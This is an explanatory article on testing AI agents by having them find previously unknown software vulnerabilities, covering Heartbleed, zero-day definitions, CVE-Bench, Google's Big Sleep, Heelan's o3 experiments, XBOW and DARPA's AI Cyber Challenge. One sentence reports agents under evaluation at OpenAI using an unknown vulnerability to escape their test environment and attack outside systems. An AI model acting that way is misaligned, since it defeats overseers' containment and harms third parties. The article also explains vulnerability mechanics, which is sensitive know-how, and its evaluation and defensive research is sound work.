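# Discovery of previously unknown software vulnerabilities as a test of AI cyber capability

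## What an unknown vulnerability is and how AI hacking ability is tested

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to do something the program's owner never meant to allow, such as reading private data or taking control of the machine. Developers fix these flaws once someone reports them, but any large program is likely to contain some that nobody has reported. Security researchers call these zero-day vulnerabilities because the developers have had zero days to write a fix. Since 2024, researchers have tested AI systems by giving them the code of programs in real use and checking whether they find zero-day vulnerabilities.

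Nearly all of these systems combine a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text and code, with a harness. The harness consists of the prompts, tools and control code that let the model open files, run commands and act on the results. Researchers call the combination an agent. Most earlier tests gave agents hacking puzzles or flaws with a published description, so the testers knew the right answer in advance. When the flaw is unknown, they have no answer to compare against, so someone has to check afterwards whether the agent found a real flaw.

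### From coding mistake to attack

The Fuzzing Project's *Tutorial* introduces memory errors with a program a few lines long. The program sets aside memory for two numbers, which C labels 0 and 1, and then reads number 2, which doesn't exist. It treats whatever lies next in memory as that number and keeps running, without a crash or warning.

Heartbleed, one of the best-known security bugs, was a mistake in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL supported a "heartbeat", in which one computer sends another a short message and states its length, and the second computer sends the message back to show that the connection is alive. The code didn't check that the stated length matched the real one. A sender could supply a few bytes, claim to have sent 60,000, and receive tens of thousands of extra bytes from the server's memory, which could include passwords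 and encryption keys. A doctoral student wrote the feature. An OpenSSL maintainer (someone who looks after an open-source project and reviews the changes and bug reports that others submit) reviewed the code, missed the mistake and added it to the project on the last day of 2011.

Fuzzing is the standard way to search for such bugs automatically. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Some fuzzers, such as LLVM's libFuzzer, also record which parts of the code each input reaches and use this to guide the search. But a fuzzer that only detects crashes will miss the error in the tutorial's program, because that error doesn't cause one. Developers therefore build a test copy of their software with a sanitizer, a tool that checks for memory errors as the program runs. When the tutorial's program is built with a sanitizer called AddressSanitizer, it produces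 an error message that identifies the faulty line and the four bytes it should not have read. The Fuzzing Project warns that these checks slow a program down significantly, which is one reason to use them only in test copies.

Heartbleed was not hard to find with a fuzzer and a sanitizer. Hanno Böck, who runs the Fuzzing Project, showed this a year after the bug became public. In *How Heartbleed could've been found* (2015), he describes a fairly simple combination of the two tools that found the bug again without any prior knowledge of it or of the heartbeat feature. In Google's tutorial *Finding Heartbleed*, the reader runs a fuzzer against a sanitizer build of the old OpenSSL code and waits for a "heap-buffer-overflow" report, which means that the program has read past the end of a block of memory.

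The input that sets off such a report is a proof of concept. It shows that the flaw is real and can be triggered, but it gains an attacker nothing by itself. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw to get something. Turning a proof of concept for Heartbleed into an exploit took little work, since an attacker only had to repeat the request and search what came back. Within days of the announcement, at least two researchers had extracted the private key from a server that Cloudflare had set up as a challenge, and a thief had used the bug to steal the social insurance numbers of 900 Canadian taxpayers. Other memory bugs take far more work to exploit, because the attacker has to overwrite memory in exactly the right place and get past defences designed to prevent this.

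Neel Mehta of Google's security team reported Heartbleed privately to OpenSSL on 1 April 2014. Six days later OpenSSL released a fix and the bug became public as CVE-2014-0160. A CVE record is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Heartbleed was now a known vulnerability, or n-day, but some 309,000 public web servers still had the flaw in June 2014. Telling the developers privately and giving them a fixed period before publication is called coordinated disclosure. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) give the usual period as 90 days in *SoK*, a survey of AI vulnerability research that has not yet been peer reviewed. They point out that this practice assumes discoveries are rare enough that nobody else is likely to find the flaw while the developers work on it. They cite an estimate that outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-day vulnerabilities in a year.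 Heartbleed was an exception, since nobody reported it for two years and then Google and a Finnish company, Codenomicon, found it independently at about the same time.

### Three meanings of "zero-day"

People use the term "zero-day" for three different things, and claims about AI systems often depend on which one the speaker means. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *zero day attack* defines the attack as one that exploits a "previously unknown" vulnerability. In this sense, which a test of discovery requires, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

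Analysts who track real attacks define zero-days differently. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), the yearly review by Google's threat intelligence group, defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was public. It counted 90 in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. A flaw that an AI system finds and its operators privately report is not counted if it is patched before anyone exploits it. A flaw that the developers already know about is counted if attackers exploit it before the patch is public. So if a company claims that its model found several hundred zero-days, comparing that number with 90 does not show that the model outdid the world's attackers. Heartbleed was a zero-day in NIST's sense for two years, but people still dispute whether it was ever one in Google's sense. Old server logs contain traces that may come from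 attackers using it months before the announcement, but a harmless scanning tool leaves the same traces.

The third meaning comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) tested agents on 14 flaws in web software that already had CVE records, published between February and May 2024. They call these flaws zero-day vulnerabilities because they did not describe them to the agents, and they acknowledge that sources use the term differently. They chose flaws published after the training data for the agents' model, GPT-4, ended, and made sure that the agents did not look up the answers. Their best system, in which a planning agent sent out specialists in particular kinds of attack, exploited 42% of the flaws within five tries.

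A year later, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) built this distinction into a benchmark of 40 critical flaws in web applications, all published in May and June 2024. In the "zero-day setting", the agent gets the application's address and a list of permitted goals. In the "one-day setting", it also gets the public description of the flaw. The usage has spread to AI companies' own documents. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents, lists a zero-day result on CVE-Bench from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. Such a score measures whether an agent can locate a flaw without a hint, but it does not show that the agent found anything new. The late publication dates also become less of a safeguard over time, since a flaw from the spring of 2024 may well be in the training data of a model built in 2025 or 2026.

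### The usual order of difficulty

Tests of AI hacking ability can be roughly ordered by how much help the AI gets, from most to least.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Who holds the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | Break into a purpose-built exercise and recover a hidden string | The puzzle's author |
| Described known vulnerability | Trigger or exploit it in real software, starting from the description | Anyone who reads the public record |
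| Planted vulnerability | Search real code for a flaw that the organisers put there on purpose | The organisers alone |
| Unknown vulnerability | Search real code that may contain nothing to find | Nobody |
| Exploit on a hardened system | Turn a flaw into an attack that gets past modern defences | Nobody beforehand, though success is easy to observe |

Puzzles are easy to score because the agent either returns the hidden string or does not. In presenting CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues object that puzzles are abstractions, whereas attacking a real application requires an agent to work out how its parts fit together. Realistic tests take more work to build. For each flaw in CVE-Bench, the team set up the vulnerable application and built a working reference exploit, which took 5 to 24 hours of a person's time, or 200 to 960 hours for the whole set. A grading program then checks each application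 for any of eight outcomes, such as a new file in a forbidden place or an altered database table. Even a test built with this much work can be faulty. *CyberEvolver* uses a revised version of CVE-Bench because later auditors found that parts of the original evaluation did not measure what they should.

Having to find a flaw as well as exploit it makes a task harder, but how much harder varies between tests. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had the CVE description and 7% when it did not. The gap was much smaller on CVE-Bench, where *CyberEvolver* lists the best original results as 12.5% with the description and 10% without. One plausible reason is that those agents could rarely build the exploit even when told where the flaw was. The harness also affects results. In the experiment with 14 web flaws,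 the team of specialist agents succeeded 4.3 times as often on a single try as one GPT-4 agent working alone, with the same underlying model. Newer models are far better than those tested here, so these percentages are now useful mainly for showing that finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, which can be hard to distinguish in a single score.

The "zero-day setting" of a benchmark falls between the second and third rows of the table, since the agent must search but the answer is public. With a newly planted vulnerability, the answer is not public. Planting flaws also lets the organisers measure precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall, the share of all the flaws present that the agent found, although the recall figure covers only the flaws the organisers know about. An agent may also succeed through a flaw that the test does not list. In one run of a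 2024 web experiment, an agent logged in to flusity-CMS, a program for managing websites, and published a post containing hidden code. The attack worked, but through a flaw other than the one in the CVE record. Zhu and colleagues noticed because they read the agents' logs by hand. An automatic check for the listed flaw alone would have recorded a failure. Flaws written for a contest also may not resemble those that programmers make by accident. Lbath and colleagues treat results on planted flaws, puzzles and reproduced flaws as supporting evidence, and rest their main conclusions on work with real software.

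Recall cannot be measured in the fourth row, because nobody knows how many flaws the agent missed. Precision can still be measured, since maintainers can judge every flaw the agent reports and a sanitizer can confirm many memory errors without their help. Lbath and colleagues grade systems by precision for this reason.

The last row adds defences. Phones and browsers run risky code inside sandboxes, which confine the damage, so a single flaw is often not enough for a usable attack. Charrier and colleagues describe an attack on Android devices that chained three flaws, one in a graphics library, one in the Chrome browser and one in the graphics driver. An agent that finds one such flaw has made a real discovery but may still be far from a usable attack.

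This order is only a tendency, and an easy unknown bug in neglected code may take less skill than a hard known one. Heartbleed was unknown for two years in software that much of the web relied on, yet Böck's simple set-up was enough to find it. The flaws in CVE-Bench were public and came with a description, but the best agents of early 2025 still failed on 35 of the 40. We therefore learn little about a model's skill from hearing that it "found a zero-day" unless we also know how hard other people had already searched the same code. Lbath and colleagues account for this in their scale by reserving the top grade for systems that reach an expert's precision on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years.

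### For and against testing on unknown flaws

Unknown flaws are useful for testing mainly because nobody has published the answer, so a model cannot have learned it beforehand. A high score on known flaws may partly reflect training-data contamination, which is the presence of a test's answer or a close copy in the model's training data. Finding unknown flaws is also the ability that would let an AI system break into fully patched software. AI companies use thresholds of cyber ability, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level, to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Lbath and colleagues report that in July 2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their test environment, then attacked outside systems. A successful test also finds a flaw that somebody can fix. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in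 LLMs* reports that the company, which evaluates models for AI developers, unintentionally found three zero-day vulnerabilities when it widened its tests to more realistic software. Two were in Soft Serve, a program for hosting code, and one was in QuickJS, which runs JavaScript. The maintainers have fixed all three. Each such finding raises the questions of whether the flaw was really unknown or someone had already fixed a near-copy in public, whether an attacker could have exploited it, and whether the fix reached the software's users.

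A drawback of this kind of test is that it has no answer key. If an agent searches a program and reports nothing, the program may be sound or the agent may be weak, and there is no way to tell which from the result alone. Luck also matters more than in a test with fixed tasks, because a single find may come from one lucky run in a thousand or from a target that happened to be full of easy bugs. The search takes computing time, and checking its results takes the time of experts, who are scarcer. Much of the checking also falls to people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, could confirm only about 5% of the reports they received in 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues, who also found that outside maintainers had fixed between 5% and 26% of the flaws sent to them in bulk. Some of that backlog is older than language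 models, since the 26% figure comes from an automated fuzzing service for the Linux kernel. Anyone judging an announced discovery would therefore want to know how many runs and targets were tried, how many of the agent's reports were wrong, and who checked them.

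## The first unknown bugs found by language models, 2024 to 2025

Three early cases answer those questions to very different degrees. Google's agent Big Sleep found a flaw in the database program SQLite in 2024, but Google published little about failed attempts. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan came across a new flaw in the Linux kernel while counting how often OpenAI's model o3 could find an old one. By June 2025 a start-up called XBOW had sent about 1,060 reports to companies, and the companies decided which were genuine. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones involved, so the success rates don't reflect what current models can do.

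### Project Naptime

Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, a harness built at Project Zero, the Google team that looks for zero-day vulnerabilities. Glazunov and Brand (2024), who had been working on Naptime since mid-2023, tested it on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta. In Meta's test, a model received the source code of a small C++ program with a memory flaw and had to reply with a single input that would trigger the flaw. It could not run the program or write out any reasoning. Models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand thought the test was unrealistically hard, since a human researcher forms a guess, tries it, and revises it when it fails.

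Naptime gave the model four tools. A code browser showed the source of any function or variable and listed the places that referred to it. A Python interpreter did calculations and built precise inputs. A debugger ran the target program, paused it at chosen points and showed the values in memory. The agent used a reporter to declare success or give up, and a separate controller checked any declared success by confirming that the program had crashed. The target was built with AddressSanitizer, so silent memory errors counted as crashes too. Glazunov and Brand ran many short, independent attempts because the models of the time were poor at pursuing several ideas within one long attempt.

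On the benchmark's buffer overflow tests, where the model has to write past the end of a block of memory, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 out of 1 on a single attempt with Meta's prompt. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 with ten. The gain was smaller on the harder memory corruption tests. Glazunov and Brand found that many of these had an unintended shortcut, an internal check that almost any odd character would trip. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 on a single attempt with Naptime, against 0.26 with Meta's prompt and a sanitizer. With twenty attempts, it scored 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 with the other setup. On these tests, the tools made little difference to the first attempt and helped mainly by letting the agent try repeatedly and check each result.

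Glazunov and Brand did not think this made the models useful to professionals. In the benchmark there was always a bug that the model could reach through the program's ordinary input, but much of the work on real software is deciding where to look and what an attacker can control.

### The SQLite flaw

Project Zero and Google DeepMind then developed Naptime into Big Sleep and tried it on SQLite. Google Project Zero (2024) describes the method as variant analysis, which starts from a bug that developers have already fixed and looks for similar ones elsewhere. Attackers had repeatedly exploited such variants, and the team thought that a concrete starting point suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search of the whole program.

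The team collected recent commits (recorded changes to a project's code) and removed those that were trivial or only changed documentation. For each of the rest, they gave the agent the developers' description and the exact lines changed, and asked it to check the current code for related problems that might remain.

In the successful run, the agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a large change to the way SQLite handles the conditions in a query. It tried to adapt the developers' own test, but the test needed an extension that was missing from this copy of SQLite. The agent looked for a built-in substitute and chose `generate_series`, a feature that produces a table of consecutive numbers. A query using it crashed the program. Until then the agent had only a vague idea of what it was looking for, and its test had set off a slightly different bug from the one it was pursuing. After the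 crash it worked out the cause and reduced the trigger to one line:

`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

SQLite numbers a table's columns from zero, but in one field it also uses −1 to mean the ROWID, a row's built-in identifier. The code behind `generate_series` did not handle this case and converted the −1 to position −2 in a short list, so it wrote to memory just before the list began. In the agent's test copy, the crash came from an assertion, a check that stops the program when a value is out of range. Release copies leave out such checks, so the write would instead damage a pointer, a stored memory address, that the program used a moment later. Project Zero judged that an attacker could probably exploit this.

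The search began as a hunt for variants, but the team acknowledges that the bug it found was only loosely related to the change the agent started from, and adds that this often happens to human researchers too. The starting point still narrowed the search. Lbath and colleagues place this first version of Big Sleep at level 3 on their autonomy scale, which runs from 0 to 5. At that level, an agent plans and runs the task itself, but a person still prepares each target or helps when the agent gets stuck.

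Existing fuzzers had missed the flaw despite years of fuzzing SQLite, largely because of how they were set up. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, tested a copy of SQLite without `generate_series`, and another set-up used an older version of the function that did not have the bug. Project Zero therefore ran a well-known fuzzer, AFL, on the same program that the agent had searched. AFL did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time, even though its starting examples contained the necessary keywords. The team admits that AFL is poorly suited to database queries, since SQLite rejects most random text as invalid, and that a fuzzer written for this target would probably have been at least as effective as the agent.

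Project Zero reported the bug in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it had appeared in an official release. The agent had found a recent bug in code that the usual tools were not checking, which is easier than finding one that experts have overlooked for a decade.

Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. One confirmed case is enough to prove that the ability exists, and this one doesn't rest on Google's account alone, since the query is public and the developers accepted the bug. It doesn't show how often the agent succeeds, and the team did not publish how many commits it tried, how many runs it made on each, what they cost or how many false leads the agent followed. People also helped the agent by sorting the commits, supplying a copy with the assertions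 switched on, and choosing SQLite, which they picked after another team's system found a less serious bug there during a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

### What Big Sleep did next

Big Sleep's next well-known find was also in SQLite, but this time attackers already knew about the flaw. In 2025 Google Cloud announced that Google's threat intelligence group and Big Sleep had together identified a critical vulnerability that attackers were about to use, in time to stop them. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* identifies it as CVE-2025-6965. SQLite's developers did not know of the flaw, so it still counts as previously unknown. But the search again began with a clue, in this case intelligence about attackers' plans, and outsiders cannot tell how much the clue helped.

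In August 2025 Google published 20 flaws found by its Big Sleep agent. The affected software included a multimedia framework, printer filters and Redis, a widely used data store, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*. Google spokesperson Kimberly Samra said that the agent found and reproduced each flaw without human help, and that a human expert checked each one before Google reported it (Dataconomy, 2025).

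By October 2026, Google had reported 87 flaws found by Big Sleep, and developers had fixed 82 of them, according to Lbath and colleagues. This is 94%, about the same as the share fixed among the flaws that Project Zero's human researchers reported from 2019 to 2021. The figure is good evidence that developers found the reports worth acting on. But because an expert checked the agent's findings before Google reported them, it measures the agent and the expert together and doesn't show how many candidates the expert rejected.

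Google has since applied the approach to its own browser on a much larger scale. Google's account of Chrome's security work says that Naptime led to Big Sleep, which found bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code in 2025, and then to a new harness for Gemini, built in early 2026. SecurityWeek reports that two consecutive versions of Chrome then contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 versions combined, and that Google credits the new harness. An earlier version, Chrome 145, fixed another flaw found with AI, which had been there for 13 years and let attackers escape the browser's sandbox. That find is stronger evidence of skill than the SQLite bug of 2024, because experts had been scrutinizing Chrome's code all that time.

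### Heelan's hundred runs

Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (2025) is useful because it supplies the missing success rate. Heelan had been examining ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. He had already found a flaw by hand, now CVE-2025-37778, and when OpenAI released o3 he tested the model on it. A flaw that the tester has just found himself serves much the same purpose as a planted one. Heelan then gave o3 a wider search.

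The known flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program frees a block of memory and then keeps using it. An attacker who can fill that memory with other data in the meantime may be able to take control. When a client that already had a valid session logged in again using Kerberos, a standard login system, ksmbd freed its record of the user. If the new login then failed, other parts of the code could still try to read the record. To find the flaw, a model had to work out how to reach the code that freed the record, how to make the login fail in the right way, and where else the record was used. Heelan estimated that he could explain the whole path to a colleague in ten minutes.

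His set-up was much simpler than Google's. He gave o3 no tools and no way to run code. Each run used one prompt containing about 3,300 lines of code, a short explanation of ksmbd and an instruction to look for use-after-free flaws. Heelan also strongly urged the model to report nothing rather than something false, although he had not tested whether this helped. He chose the code by a rule that an automated tool could follow, taking the handler for one SMB command and the functions it called, down to three levels. But he picked three levels because he already knew the flaw and knew that this depth would include all the code relevant to it.

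Out of 100 runs, o3 found the flaw in 8 and concluded in 66 that there was no bug. Heelan counts another 28 reports as false, so a little under a quarter of the bugs o3 reported were real. He does not explain why these figures add up to 102, but the difference is too small to change the result. Two older Anthropic models did worse on the same test, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 finding the flaw in 3 runs out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

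Heelan then gave o3 the handlers for all the SMB commands at once, about 12,000 lines in total, and ran it another 100 times. This was closer to a real search because it no longer pointed the model at the right command. The model found the known flaw only once. A single success gives a very rough estimate of the true rate, and 100-run searches would miss a flaw with a one-in-a-hundred chance per run about a third of the time. Still, the drop from 8 successes to 1 fits Heelan's remark that models do worse as their input grows, and it shows how much choosing the code in advance can help a model.

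While reading the other reports from this second experiment, Heelan found one describing a flaw he did not know about. It was another use-after-free involving the same user record, this time in the code that logs a client off. SMB allows two connections to share a session. If one connection logged off while the other was still busy, ksmbd freed the record without waiting for the second connection to finish. Finding the flaw required reasoning about events on both connections at the same time, and Heelan was not aware of any earlier public case of a language model finding a flaw of this kind. Kernel developers fixed the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-37899.

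The report also showed Heelan that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate. He had suggested clearing the pointer to the user record immediately after releasing the record. The log-off code already did this and was still vulnerable, because another connection could read the record in the brief gap between the two steps. When he reread o3's reports on the first flaw, he found that some recommended the same fix and others explained why it would not work. He suggests that he might have written a better fix if he had used the model from the start, but adds that there were probably too many false reports for him to be sure he would have read each one carefully enough to notice the problem.

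The discovery thus depended on an expert reader. Naptime's controller threw out any claim that did not end in a crash, but o3 produced only text, so someone had to judge whether it was right. Heelan puts the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. He knew ksmbd well and had previously exploited session sharing himself, so he could recognise the one valuable report. Someone without that background might have discarded it. Heelan did not record how long the reading took, but the computing was modest, at roughly 100,000 input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) per run, or about ten million for the second experiment.

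Because Heelan published his failures, others can see how unreliable a single run of o3 was on this code. However, his rates apply to one known flaw, and there is no comparable rate for unknown ones. Even then, so many false reports were avoidable. In the same month, according to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs reported by RepoAudit, an agent built to audit whole projects. In October 2026, a published harness used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that anyone can download, to look for bugs in a production codebase, and 94.5% of its reports proved true. Bugs found with language models are now common enough that the Linux kernel's maintainers ask people to treat them as already public, because they assume others can find them too.

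### XBOW and outside judges

Heelan judged o3's reports himself, whereas XBOW, which sells an AI system for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems), had outsiders judge its system's reports. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, published in June 2025, describes how the company first tried the system on capture-the-flag puzzles, some bought in and some newly written so that no model could have seen them in training. The company then used the system to look for zero-day vulnerabilities in open-source projects, with the source code available. Finally, it tested the system on live websites, without access to their code, through HackerOne, a platform on which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws. Some of these companies pay a bounty for each valid report, and others only promise to read the reports.

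HackerOne listed far more targets than XBOW could test. XBOW built a scoring system to pick the most promising ones, using signals such as login forms, the technology behind a site and the number of pages it could reach. It compared the text and screenshots of sites to avoid testing near-copies. XBOW used language models to read the rules of each company's programme, with some manual correction. At one point, a company removed XBOW from its programme because the rules did not allow automatic scanners.

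When the system flagged a possible flaw, a separate program called a validator checked it. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run code in another visitor's browser, the validator opened the page in a real browser and checked whether the planted code ran. Some validators used a language model, but Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who led the work, preferred ordinary programs. In NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, he gives reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". XBOW's security staff then read each report before sending it, as HackerOne required for automated tools.

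| Company's decision | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | Accepted and fixed |
| Triaged | 303 | Accepted as real, mostly without a fix |
| Duplicate | 208 | Somebody had already reported it |
| Informative | 209 | Noted, but not accepted as a flaw that needed action |
| Not applicable | 36 | Rejected, or withdrawn by XBOW |
| New or pending | 158 | No decision yet |

Lbath and colleagues treat the first five rows as closed, which gives 886 reports, and count 72% of them as genuine. That share includes duplicates, which show that the system recognises real flaws but not that it finds unknown ones, because the company already had the information. Without the duplicates, 433 of the 886 reports, or 49%, described a flaw that was both real and new to the company. Some of the "informative" reports may also have described real flaws, since XBOW says many came from programmes whose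 rules excluded whole types of problem. The 130 fixes are 12% of all submissions, but that share is a poor measure of accuracy because most of the companies behind the "triaged" reports had acknowledged the problem without fixing it.

Outside judges make the evidence stronger. The companies run the software and have to deal with the consequences, so they have little reason to favour XBOW, and those that pay bounties have a reason to be strict. They can also tell whether they already knew about a flaw, which a researcher working alone usually cannot. Their decisions were less favourable than XBOW's own summary suggests. XBOW states that the programmes confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but the same article lists 245 reports that they marked as informative or not applicable.

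The count still came from XBOW itself, however. Lbath and colleagues rate XBOW's system at level 4 for autonomy, meaning that it completed the task on a given target without human help. They do not treat the check before submission as such help. They date this level to June 2025 if they accept a developer's reports about its own system, and to August if they require checkable details or independent confirmation.

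The results also give little indication of how often the system succeeds on a given target. XBOW reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard, ahead of thousands of human researchers, but it could scan thousands of websites at once and had chosen the promising ones in advance. It did not publish how many sites it tested without finding anything, or what the work cost. Most of the targets were individual companies' websites, where a flaw the owner didn't know about can still be of a very familiar kind. One exception was a previously unknown vulnerability affecting more than 2,000 machines that ran GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product for connecting to an office network from outside.

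Other companies have since extended this kind of testing. Lbath and colleagues cite a May 2026 comparison of XBOW with a rival product, Aikido Attack, in which an outside security firm confirmed 96% of Aikido Attack's findings. They also cite an October 2026 announcement by the company Tenzai that a freely downloadable model had powered the top-ranked operation among HackerOne's programmes for disclosing flaws.

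## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The companies that judged XBOW's reports could tell which were right, but nobody could count the flaws its system had missed. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ran from 2023 to 2025, the organisers planted a known number of flaws in copies of real open-source projects, so they could calculate what share the competing systems found. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, so researchers can compare planted and natural flaws in the same code.

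### The rules of the contest

DARPA's similar earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016), used simplified programs on an artificial computer design. Team Atlanta, which won the new contest, explains in *ATLANTIS* (2025) that the AI Cyber Challenge instead used real open-source software of the kind that health care and energy systems depend on. All the projects were in C or Java. Each team built a "cyber reasoning system" that had to find and fix flaws without human help. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchIsland* that the team could not touch the system once it was running, so a single failure could stop it for good.

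According to DARPA (2024), the systems in the August 2024 semifinal searched five projects, found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. They also found one real bug in SQLite. A post on the open-source security mailing list oss-sec (2024) credits the discovery to Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, and DARPA gave each of them $2 million and a year to improve its system.

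The fullest analysis of the final is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). They had the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems, but they are not neutral, because many belonged to Team Atlanta and others came from rival teams or from Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest. In the final, each system ran without human help for about 143 hours, with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. In a "full scan" it had to search a whole project, and in a "delta scan" it looked for flaws introduced by a given set of changes.

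A proof of concept, which the contest called a proof of vulnerability, earned 1 to 2 points. A patch earned 3 to 6, because a fix saves developers more work than a demonstration that the flaw exists. Systems earned up to 1 point for judging whether a warning from a code scanner was correct. They could also group a proof, a patch and a scanner warning that concerned the same flaw, gaining up to 7 points if the grouping was right and losing up to 7 if it was wrong. For everything except these groups, a last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. Systems also lost part of their score on a challenge if many of their submissions were wrong, but the penalty was only 6% when half were wrong and 13% when 60% were.

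The organisers tested each patch against the proofs of concept from every team, and after the contest they checked the patches by hand.

### Fuzzing combined with language models

The organisers took the projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, or added them to it. Such projects come with small programs that each pass generated inputs to one part of the code. Fuzzing specialists call these programs harnesses, but "test driver" avoids confusion with the unrelated harness around a model.

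Fuzzing works badly on programs that, like SQLite, reject most random inputs as invalid. For example, if a flaw is in the code that reads forms inside PDF files, the fuzzer cannot reach that code until it happens to produce a valid PDF with a form in it. A language model can read the code, work out what format the program expects and write a short Python script that produces a suitable file. The fuzzer can then make thousands of variations on that file.

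Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, ran many such methods in parallel and let them share results. Before the contest, the team collected useful inputs from public fuzzing databases. During the contest, language models wrote more inputs, and when the fuzzers stopped reaching new code, the models looked for what was blocking the fuzzers. Atlantis also used concolic execution, which works out the conditions an input must meet to follow a given path through the program, then solves for an input that meets them.

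Another part of Atlantis started from the code, using language models and conventional scanners to pick out places that looked dangerous and discard the unlikely ones. One agent then tried to write an input that reached the suspicious line, and another tried to modify that input to trigger the flaw. When the agents failed, the fuzzers varied the inputs that had come close. The agents also took over inputs from the fuzzers that reached a dangerous line but triggered nothing. For repairs, Atlantis had eight different patching agents and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed its tests.

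Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that finished second, gave language models a narrower role in its system, Buttercup. Its engineers divided the work into fixed steps and used a model only where conventional tools fell short, for instance to write test inputs for the fuzzers. They avoided the most powerful reasoning models because they thought cheaper ones could handle such well-defined steps. Buttercup cost $39,600 to run in the final, against $103,300 for Atlantis. Most of the difference was in cloud computing, and the two teams spent similar amounts on language models.

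The Fuzzing Brain team, one of the smallest, finished fourth with a much simpler design. Language models wrote over 90% of the system's code. It ran basic fuzzing alongside 23 scripts, each of which had a model try a different strategy.

### The planted flaws

Andrew Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, presented the results in August 2025. His slides, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, list 53 challenges drawn from 28 repositories and 70 planted flaws, of which the systems found 54 and patched 43. DARPA later corrected the 70 to 63 in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems therefore found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% in the semifinal, and patched 68%, up from 25%. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. The figure of 70 still circulates, partly because DARPA repeated it in a September podcast,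 *AIxCC* (2025).

DARPA's figure of 54 million lines of code apparently counts the same code again each time it appeared in a challenge. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, has 4.9 million lines and appeared in seven challenges. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, the 24 projects behind the 48 scored challenges contain fewer than 10 million lines in total. The other five challenges did not count towards the score because they had no test drivers.

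The seven systems together found 86% of the planted flaws, but none came close to that alone. The organisers accepted 43 distinct proofs of concept from Team Atlanta, some of which may not have been for planted flaws, so its system, Atlantis, found at most 68% of the planted flaws. Buttercup found 28 flaws, or at most 44% of those planted.

Carney put the total cost of computing and language models at $359,000, or about $152 per success, counting every correct proof, patch, scanner judgement and group. That implies about 2,400 successes, but Zhang and colleagues' counts, which leave out duplicates, come to only about 430, or roughly $830 each. The $152 figure probably includes repeats, since one team's system, Lacrosse, produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Buttercup's results give a clearer cost per flaw. Its 28 flaws and 19 patches cost $39,600, or about $1,400 per flaw, not counting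 the cost of building the system.

### What decided the score

The table gives each team's results from the final, as reported by Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | Main approach | Points for finding flaws | Final score | Spent on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many methods side by side | 79.6 | 392.8 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | Fixed steps, with models filling gaps | 52.4 | 219.4 | $21,100 |
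| Theori | Agents investigating suspected bugs | 54.3 | 210.7 | $11,500 |
| Fuzzing Brain | Basic fuzzing and 23 model strategies | 52.3 | 153.7 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 53 components covering every task | 47.8 | 135.9 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Mostly conventional fuzzing | 70.1 | 105.0 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | Fuzzing, with several models for analysis | 1.5 | 9.6 | $600 |

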